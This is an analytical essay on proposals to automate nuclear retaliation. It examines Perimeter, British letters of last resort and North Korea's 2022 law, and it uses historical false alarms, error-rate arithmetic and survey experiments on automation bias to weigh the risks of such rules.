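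The historian Peter Hennessy reported that British submarine commanders check whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting as one way to tell whether the government is gone. A commander hidden at sea can take far longer to decide this than a president facing incoming missiles. British crews do not need a code from London to launch, so they can carry out the prime minister's letter even after every link to the capital has failed.

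Like the president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a prime minister decides in peacetime what should be done after an attack. But the prime minister's letter applies only if the state has been destroyed, and people must judge whether that has happened.

Rivals know that the letters exist but not what they contain. A prime minister who rejects retaliation can therefore write "do not retaliate" and still benefit from an enemy's uncertainty, provided he keeps his views private. James Callaghan told Hennessy after leaving office that he would have ordered the weapons used if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Jeremy Corbyn, as leader of the opposition, said in 2015 that he would not use them. If he had become prime minister, an enemy might have guessed what his letter said.

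### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea has publicly announced a law, passed in September 2022, under which a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if the command system over its nuclear forces "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* takes this English wording from the state news agency. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

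The law sets a much lower threshold than Perimeter's three conditions. Kim Jong Un can still be alive and in contact, and the attack can be non-nuclear. A conventional missile aimed at a command bunker could apparently be enough, and perhaps a cyberattack. According to NK News' *Full text* (2022), the law also lists five cases in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons, and it allows a strike when the country's leaders think an attack, even a non-nuclear one, is imminent.

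The law also gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons, so "automatically" may mean that he has given the order in advance and subordinates must carry it out without asking again, rather than that a computer launches the missiles. Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's arsenal, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed, which would be pre-delegation. The law is good evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to believe, but it doesn't show what sensors or software the country has, or what its officers would do.

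The clause is fairly clearly meant to deter strikes on the North Korean leadership. The United States and South Korea have practised such strikes in joint exercises, according to the Arms Control Association, which reads the clause the same way. The Korea Economic Institute's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* describes the command provisions as part of an effort to make the country's nuclear posture more credible. Unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea told its enemies about its rule, as deterrence theory recommends. But an enemy cannot tell which attacks would count as endangering the command system. In a conventional war, South Korea might bomb an ordinary headquarters without knowing that nuclear orders also passed through it.

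### Medvedev's reminder

Russia's system came up in a public quarrel in the summer of 2025 between President Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council. Trump had been setting Russia deadlines to end its war in Ukraine, and Medvedev wrote that each ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. Trump called him a failed former president and told him to watch his words. On 31 July, Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", according to DW.

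The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case such statements were "more than just that", as quoted in Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). He did not say which remark had prompted him. He also did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, as The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025) noted. The Navy and the Pentagon would not say whether any submarines had moved, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped* (2025).

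Neither Medvedev nor Trump risked much. Medvedev did not claim that Russia had activated Perimeter or say what would trigger it, and he is not one of the three officials who carry Russia's nuclear briefcases. The United States always has nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, so two more, if they moved at all, added little to its ability to retaliate. Trump met Putin in Alaska two weeks later.

Here, a nuclear gesture followed the mention of a dead hand, whereas Lowther and McGiffin expect an announced one to restrain the other side. The mention was a vague insult in a quarrel between politicians, so it is a poor test of a formal announcement in a real crisis. But it shows that the other side may answer such a reminder in public, where backing down is harder.

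### The last step and the lack of a test

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who or what decides | Did rivals know? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Prior activation, lost contact, nuclear explosions | Probably officers in a bunker | Not officially during the Cold War | Conflicting interviews; official confirmation that it exists |
| US pre-delegation | Attack on the United States, president unreachable | Senior commanders | Not officially | Declassified orders, partly censored |
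| Emergency Rocket Communications System | A launch order that other links cannot carry | Whoever gives the order | Its existence was public | Good on equipment |
| British letters | Apparent destruction of the government | Prime minister in advance, then the submarine commander | Yes, but not the contents | Good on procedure; contents secret |
| North Korea's law | Attack that endangers nuclear command | Unclear | Yes | Public text; nothing on how it works |

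Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would go further than the American, British and probable Soviet arrangements because it would launch on warning without a person completing the final step, even if the president were alive. North Korea's clause might permit an equally fast launch, but nobody outside the country knows whether it does.

If Surikov and Danilevich are right, the Soviet case is the strongest evidence against automatic mode. Soviet leaders feared decapitation and distrusted delegation, and their engineers had a design for an automatic trigger, but their generals rejected it. Lowther could reply that the generals were judging 1980s technology and that better software might have changed their minds. That would answer the objection that the trigger was unreliable, but the generals would still have needed some way to stop a mistaken launch.

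These cases do not show that a prepared response prevented an attack. The nuclear powers did not attack one another with nuclear weapons before or after Perimeter was introduced, and all of them had other reasons for caution, including the missiles their rivals would still have after a first strike. The absence of an accidental launch is also weak evidence that such systems are safe, because leaders were meant to activate Perimeter only in a grave crisis and it may have been off for nearly all of its four decades.

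## How often a rule would fire by mistake: false alarms and error rates

Missile warning systems have a much longer record of mistakes than Perimeter, because they run all the time and Perimeter may have been switched off for most of its existence. Automatic mode would act on the output of a warning system, so this record gives some idea of how often automatic mode might launch missiles at a country that had not attacked.

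### How often the sensors raise an alarm

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two US senators who investigated a series of false alerts, gives the most detailed official count. It describes three levels of emergency telephone conference. A missile display conference evaluates an ambiguous detection. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers and starts to protect the forces, for example by getting bomber crews to their aircraft. A missile attack conference includes the president.

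In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. A possible threat arose about every five days in 1979 and more than twice a week in early 1980. Only four of these events over the 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, and none had ever led to a missile attack conference.

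The four conferences had little in common in their causes. A radar detected a falling rocket body and generated a launch report. Simulated data got into a NORAD computer. The Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed for a time to be heading towards the United States. Finally, a computer chip failed. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, counts a fifth conference, held when the chip failed again. But The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, puts the response to the second failure below the level of those conferences.

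These figures leave out some equipment faults. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications gear might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records. NORAD then spent more than $16 million on fixes, but GAO found in 1985 that the false events were still happening. Comparable figures for recent years are not public.

### Five alarms

To test the 2024 proposal against past alarms, one has to imagine that a president had already switched the system from manual to automatic.

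In October 1960, a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that the radar had picked up echoes from the moon, and that officers quickly recognized the mistake. No satellites could yet check for launches, but the officers knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made an attack unlikely. A rule that relied on this radar alone could well have fired, but also requiring a satellite to detect rocket plumes would have prevented that.

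The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned from a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. This account comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. According to another summary by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

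According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow passed into the live warning display. Reporters heard instead that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

A rule like the 2024 one might have fired in this case. The simulated data were meant to look like a Soviet attack, so several well-designed algorithms reading them from the same computer would probably all have reported one. They would also have matched it to the scenario for a massive strike. Algorithms with direct links to the satellites and radars would have detected no attack. The outcome would have depended far more on where the data entered the system than on how good the algorithms were.

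On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack on the United States. At 2:26 a.m., screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the country, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

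Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Software could easily make the same comparisons, so a well-designed rule would probably not have fired. But NORAD's designers had not thought to include such a check, and its staff could not see what their own computer was sending to the other posts. NORAD later added the check and a way for staff to see the outgoing data.

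Strategic Air Command's duty officer was already following a simple predetermined rule that night, which was to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack. He did so on 3 June, and crews started their engines. On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, the false indication reappeared, and crews went to their aircraft again. The rule had fired by mistake twice in four days. It did little harm because the crews could switch their engines off. Hart and Goldwater thought the precaution prudent, but the command still changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

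The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five American ICBMs. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the report carried the system's highest confidence level, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds of a real attack at about even. He had a "funny feeling" in his gut and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The apparent rocket plumes turned out to be sunlight reflected from clouds.

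A rule that acted on satellite data alone would very likely have fired, and different algorithms might not have helped, because they would all have analyzed the same light. Radar would have shown that nothing was coming, but only some minutes later, and Petrov did not wait for it. He also thought it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A rule includes that sort of reason only if someone has thought of it beforehand.

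On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators tracked a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the operators feared that a single warhead might be about to explode high above Russia and blind its radars. The warning activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Specialists disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took the alarm.

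Checking one sensor against another would not have solved this problem, since a satellite with a view of the launch would have detected a real rocket burning. A rule would have fired if its designers had counted a single missile near the border as an attack. If they had not, it would have missed a real blinding strike of the kind the operators feared.

| Alarm | Cause | Rule acting on one source | Rule needing satellite and radar | Rule waiting for explosions |
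|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, 1960 | Echoes from the moon | Could fire | Would not fire | Would not fire |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on live screens | Could fire | Could fire if both checks used the same computer | Would not fire |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip | Could fire | Probably would not fire | Would not fire |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Could fire | Would not fire | Would not fire |
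| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A real research rocket | Could fire | Could fire | Would not fire |

### How safe the people were

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. But GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

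Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these events, also thinks the officials were too confident. A false alarm that coincided with real Soviet missile tests, or with a serious political crisis, could have ended worse. This matters for the 2024 proposal, under which the president would turn on automatic mode during such a crisis.

Five alarms without a launch are weak evidence that the human check is reliable. Even if people had a 45 percent chance of failing each time, they would get through all five alarms about once in 20 tries. Most of these alarms also ended before anyone asked a president to decide. Lowther and McGiffin can fairly say that nobody knows how reliable the human check is.

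Automatic mode would combine two jobs, judging whether an attack is happening and managing the response to it. Hart and Goldwater asked people in the Defense Department whether one command should do both. Nobody objected to keeping the jobs separate, and the senators recommended that they stay separate, though they noted that there had been little formal study.

### Biased inputs and trusted machines

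Software that works correctly can also mislead people if they give it bad information. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The KGB called the effort VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and supported it with a computer model that combined thousands of weighted military, economic and political indicators to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. A score that fell too low meant that the United States might be tempted to attack.

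Soviet intelligence officers abroad had to look for signs such as lights on late in government offices. Ordinary explanations for these signs were given little weight in either the collection or the model. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 US review, which concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" in 1983.

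VRYAN was only advisory, and it is hard to tell how much the computer added to fears that Soviet leaders already had. The 2024 proposal would rely on sensors rather than on reports from people who may want to please a superior. But its designers might want the software to accept weaker evidence during a crisis, when an attack is more likely. Somebody would then have to estimate how dangerous the crisis was, and that estimate could be biased in the way the KGB's was.

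The US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, early in the Iraq War of 2003. The system had classified the British Tornado as a missile, which shows how software can err when it has to fit an unfamiliar object into a list of known threats. Human operators made the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Horowitz and colleagues cite Army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. Manual mode has the same weakness, since a president who automatically accepts the recommended response gives little protection against a false alarm.

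### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about once every 14 months. The chance that an alarm is real is then

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

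where r is the chance of an attack in that hour, d the chance of detecting it, and f the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. It is easier to see with whole numbers. In 100 million hours there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

Now suppose a second, equally good sensor has to agree. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both will detect 98 of the 100 attacks, and they will give a false alarm together only once. An alarm from both is real about 99 percent of the time. The military checks satellites against radar for this reason, and the reasoning is sound.

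But if 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, the two will give about 100 joint false alarms instead of one, and only about half of all joint alarms will be real. The table also shows the result if attacks are ten times rarer.

| Arrangement | Share of alarms that are real, attack chance 1 in 1 million an hour | Share of alarms that are real, attack chance 1 in 10 million an hour | Average time between false alarms |
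|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 0.1% | 14 months |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 99% | 91% | 11,400 years |
| Two sensors, 1% of errors shared | About 50% | 9% | About 113 years |

The middle column is probably closer to the truth than the first. A one-in-a-million chance of attack each hour amounts to nearly 1 percent a year, which is high for a surprise missile attack. The assumed sensor is also better than the warning system of 1979 and 1980, when four events in 18 months reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

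### Whether different algorithms make different mistakes

Lowther and McGiffin's main protection against error is to have several differently designed algorithms perform each function. The calculation shows how much depends on the errors these algorithms share. If β is the share of one algorithm's false alarms that fool all the others too, then the chance of a joint false alarm from n algorithms is roughly

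β × f + fⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as algorithms are added, but the first doesn't change. With f at one in 10,000 and β at 1 percent, a third algorithm lowers the joint rate by only about 1 percent, and a fourth by almost nothing. Adding algorithms also makes them more likely to disagree during a real attack. If each of five algorithms independently detects 99 percent of attacks, all five would detect the same attack only 95 percent of the time.

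Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. The programs were mostly very reliable, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

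Algorithms that learn from data may share even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. That figure does not apply to missile detectors, which are a different kind of software, but they too would learn from similar data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failure among similar systems as a risk for AI generally.

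Differently designed algorithms can still catch an error that affects only one of them, such as a programming bug. They help much less when the same false input reaches all of them, as with the test data of 1979 or the sunlight of 1983. Separate sensors, computers and communications lines would probably reduce β more than separate designs would, but they are also more expensive.

Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. The 2024 design raises a similar concern because a human has to step in whenever the algorithms disagree. An enemy who could corrupt the input to one algorithm could therefore take the system out of automatic mode at the moment of an attack.

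### How low the error rate would have to be

A rule that sometimes launches by mistake could still be worth having if it prevented enough attacks. Let A₀ be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without the rule, A₁ the chance with it, and F the yearly chance that the rule launches by mistake. The rule lowers the risk of nuclear war only if

F < A₀ − A₁

Strictly, F should include only the false launches that people would not also have ordered.

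Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1 percent, and the rule cuts it by a fifth. The gain is 0.02 percentage points a year, so the rule must launch by mistake less than once in 5,000 years. The pair of sensors with 1 percent shared errors would do so about once in 113 years, more than 40 times too often. The pair with fully independent errors would meet that limit, so the result depends on a small share of common failures that is hard to measure.

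Running a real system also could not show that it was good enough, because being 95 percent confident that errors happen less than once in 5,000 years would require about 15,000 years of operation without one. In other fields, engineers run many copies at once, as airlines do, or test the parts and calculate the error rate of the whole. A country has only one national warning system, so it cannot use the first method, and the second requires knowing how likely the parts are to fail together.

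Lowther and McGiffin's best answer is that automatic mode would be on only in a crisis, when an attack is more likely and the rule has less time to fire by mistake. In a two-week crisis with a 1 percent chance of attack, using the pair of sensors with 1 percent shared errors, the chance of a false launch is about 0.03 percent, and about 97 percent of joint alarms would be real. If the rule lowered the chance of attack from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would be worth switching on.

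This is a much better result for the proposal, but it depends on the sensors working as well in a crisis as in peacetime. In a crisis, both sides may be moving forces, firing test missiles, jamming signals and attacking satellites. If false alarms became ten times as frequent and 10 percent of them appeared on both sensors, the chance of a false launch in those two weeks would rise to about 3.3 percent. That is more than three times the chance of the attack, so the rule would fail even if it deterred perfectly.

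### Published estimates of accidental war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, estimates how likely people are to start a nuclear war over a false alarm. It multiplies the rate of serious false alarms, taken partly from the American conference counts, by the chance that leaders would believe one and launch. It considers two cases, one in which a launch could happen at any time and one in which it could happen only in a crisis. The estimates range from well under a tenth of a percent to several percent a year.

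The range is so wide mainly because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so the probability has to be estimated by judgement. Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett later gathered 60 historical incidents in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018) and described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, but they did not estimate their total probability.

If the higher estimates are right, an accurate machine might make fewer fatal mistakes than presidents do, and automation could lower the risk even if it deterred nobody. This is perhaps the strongest false-alarm argument for automation. But the same software could run in manual mode, where a false match would lead to a launch only if the president accepted it, rather than every time. Automatic mode would cause fewer mistaken launches than manual mode only if presidents often ordered strikes when the software had found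 no attack.

### Testing a detector on attacks that never happened

Engineers can test whether software detects missile launches, because countries often launch test missiles and space rockets. But they have no real nuclear missile attack to test it on, and a learning system would have only simulated attacks to learn from. It might then learn features of the simulations that real attacks lack. In 1979, simulated attack data reached NORAD's screens, and a detector trained on simulations could be especially confident that such data showed a real attack.

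Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that no current simulation can capture how the whole command system would behave in a real crisis. He thinks exercises and war games help with testing but are not enough. He also warns that an error in one model could spread to connected models and grow as it spreads.

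Ordinary conditions that nobody thought to test can cause a system to fail. Horowitz and colleagues cite eight F-22 fighters in which a software fault disabled navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. NORAD's system already had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in 1981. GAO reviewed NORAD's false alarms and concluded that the test-data and chip failures had been preventable, but that an odd missile path could cause a false alarm again because no system can cover all exceptions. New weapons would create more such exceptions, since a glide vehicle's path is unlike that of any ballistic missile in the older records.

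Deliberate deception makes the problem harder. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of no complete defence against falsified data made to fool a neural network. An image made to fool one network often fools others of a different design, so a safeguard based on several algorithms may not be reliable. An attacker could poison the training data years before a crisis, or feed the algorithms false sensor data without altering them. The 1979 accident shows how false data might look from inside a command post.

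Many of these attacks would be difficult because the raw data come from military satellites and guarded radar stations, and an enemy would need to know a good deal about the software. An enemy would also have little reason to trick the United States into launching at it. It is more plausible that an enemy would use deception to hide a real attack, or that a third party would use it to make two others fight.

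### Using AI to rule out false alarms

AI could also prevent some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks. The software judges how likely it is that a tracked object is a missile from how fast and how high it is flying and what shape it has. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest broken equipment.

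Such tools might well have caught the moon echoes of 1960, the random twos of 1980 and the reflected sunlight of 1983. They would have helped less with the test data, which simulated an attack, or the Norwegian rocket, which was a real launch. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat, unlike detecting it, takes political and military context that the software may lack.

None of these uses requires a machine to launch anything. The software could even be allowed to tell officers that an alarm looks false but not to raise the alarm level by itself. It would then sometimes dismiss a real attack. For a country whose submarines would survive, that mistake would usually do much less harm than a launch against an imaginary attack, but the choice is less obvious if a country expects to lose its whole arsenal.

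### Waiting for explosions

None of the five alarms would have triggered a rule that required nuclear explosions first. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a sixth alarm, during the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. They had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

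Explosion sensors can fail too. During the November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, faulty circuits reportedly caused two stations in a network built to detect nuclear explosions to indicate one falsely. A blackout can also cut communications, so a single power failure could produce both a false report of an explosion and an apparent loss of contact with the leadership, two of the conditions for launch in a system like Perimeter. A rule would need to require several explosions, reported by more than one kind of sensor on separate power supplies.

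The added condition makes false launches much rarer, even with some shared failures. If only 1 percent of the joint false alarms from the two imperfect sensors also came with a false report of explosions, the average time between false launches would rise from about 113 years to more than 11,000, enough to meet the 5,000-year requirement in the earlier example. But the country would lose the chance to launch its silo missiles before they were hit. It would also still have to identify the attacker, which an explosion does not reveal, and the attack may have destroyed the radars that tracked the missile.

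## Experiments with people and with AI models

The case for a predetermined response rule depends partly on how people would behave. The rule deters only if a rival believes in it, and manual mode guards against false alarms only if a president sometimes rejects the machine's recommendation. Researchers can't test this behavior in a real nuclear crisis, so they have used surveys, identification tasks and war games. They have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary nuclear powers.

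### An automated threat over Estonia

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments on whether an automated nuclear threat works better than an ordinary one. The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, which Britain and the other NATO members have promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

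The threat came in two versions. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, he had announced that Russia's artificial intelligence would launch a weapon as soon as early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, with a computer making the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated one they had also confirmed that the launch system was on. Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support Britain in defying it.

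The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 British adults, each of whom read one version. People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported defying it, depending on the version.

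A real system might well include an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz left out the sentence saying that a computer would have the final say, and the matching one about Putin, in a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents again thought nuclear use was more likely under the automated threat. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

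The third survey, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 British Members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower, or roughly ten MPs, when the threat was automated. Yet the MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 percent in both versions.

The table gives the effect of automating the threat in each survey.

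| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

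The MPs' answers are puzzling because people are usually more willing to back down from a threat when they think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which is unfamiliar and cannot be reasoned with. Someone facing a possible nuclear war might back down to avoid the worst outcome even if their best estimate of the risk hasn't changed. The MPs may also have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from an unprecedented machine than from an ordinary nuclear threat.

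The second explanation would help an American dead hand very little, because a government that decides not to launch a surprise attack rarely has to explain this to anyone. The MPs read both versions, so they may also have noticed what had changed and adjusted their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this in similar surveys, but with so few respondents, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

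*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), also reports responses to a vaguer threat. In that scenario, Putin warned NATO not to attack his forces and noted that Russian radar and satellites could detect an attack, but he did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, making the nuclear threat explicit raised the MPs' opposition to defying Putin by 0.39 points, and automating the explicit threat raised it by a further 0.18. Making the threat explicit therefore had about twice the effect of automating it, and a government can do that without building anything.

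But explicit threats also have drawbacks. In the first public survey, they made people see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for a significant rise in defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to strengthen these effects, but it made no significant difference, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already shifted opinion about as far as it would go. A president who announced automatic mode instead of his usual vague warning would probably still provoke this reaction.

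### From coercion to surprise attack

In the Estonian scenario, an aggressor uses an automated threat to keep what it has seized. Lowther and McGiffin instead want to deter a surprise nuclear attack on the United States, a case Schwartz and Horowitz leave to future research. The effect might not be as large in that case, for several reasons.

A rival would probably believe a threat to retaliate after a massive attack even without automation, so automation has more room to strengthen a doubtful threat over Estonia. The exception is a rival that expects to destroy the command system first, which is the strongest case for a dead hand. The surveys did not test this case, because respondents had no reason to think anyone had damaged Russia's command system.

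The scenario also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system existed and was on. A real rival would be less sure. If it saw only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, and the effect shrank in proportion, the effect would fall from 12.3 points to about three.

The surveys are also informative about stability, because they measured fear of accidents. In the first public survey, people who read the automated version thought it over 13 points more likely that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back. In the earlier condition for a rival to refrain from striking first,

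q × L > G + p × D

the chance of retaliation is q, and p is the chance that missiles will arrive even if the rival does nothing. The survey gives a rough measure of how automation changes both. With L and D both at 100, as in the earlier example, the rise in q adds 12.3 to the left side and the rise in p adds about 13 to the right. The two nearly cancel, so the rival would be about as tempted to strike first as before.

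These figures are guesses by members of the public about an imaginary Russian machine, and the MPs' answers showed no significant change in either quantity. A rival government might reason differently. Still, an automated threat can become more believable without making a crisis safer, because what makes it believable also makes an accident seem more likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident may even help an aggressor, because the other side can reduce the danger by giving in. This fear is less useful to a country that only wants to prevent an attack, because a rival that was never going to attack would still face the risk of an accidental launch and could not reduce it by calling off an attack.

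### Whether a president would question the machine

In manual mode, automation bias would make a president too ready to accept the recommended response. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it, would have the opposite effect.

Aviation provides a well-known example of automation bias. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments showed the mistake. Three quarters of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist.

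These rates can show how much protection manual mode might give. The imperfect pair of sensors in the earlier example gave a joint false alarm about once in 113 years. If presidents accepted false recommendations as often as the pilots accepted the automated checklist, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 150 years, a small improvement on automatic mode. If they made the error only a quarter of the time, it would happen about once in 450 years. Nobody knows whether a president's error rate would fall in this range, or where, because ordering a nuclear strike is very different from shutting down an engine.

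How much people rely on AI advice seems to depend on how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also affected people's answers.

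A president may well belong in the middle group, familiar enough with AI to find it impressive but not enough to know how it fails. He would also hear the system described as highly competent, since the government would be unlikely to install one it thought unreliable. In the 2024 design, he would know that several algorithms had checked the warning and agreed, which would reassure him even if they had all received the same false data.

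*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a missile warning system had worked well for thirty years, a president would trust it more and might be less prepared to question it when it was wrong.

Training may help people rely on AI more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. All of them study military technology and decision-making, and the academy also teaches them about AI. The comparison does not prove that this training caused the difference, because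 people who choose a military academy may already differ from others. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

This is encouraging for the officers who assess warnings, but less so for the president. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. The military can require warning officers to meet such a standard, but it cannot require this of a president, who is elected. The peacetime meetings that Lowther and McGiffin propose could provide some training, but only if they included practice in recognising false alarms as well as choosing responses to real attacks.

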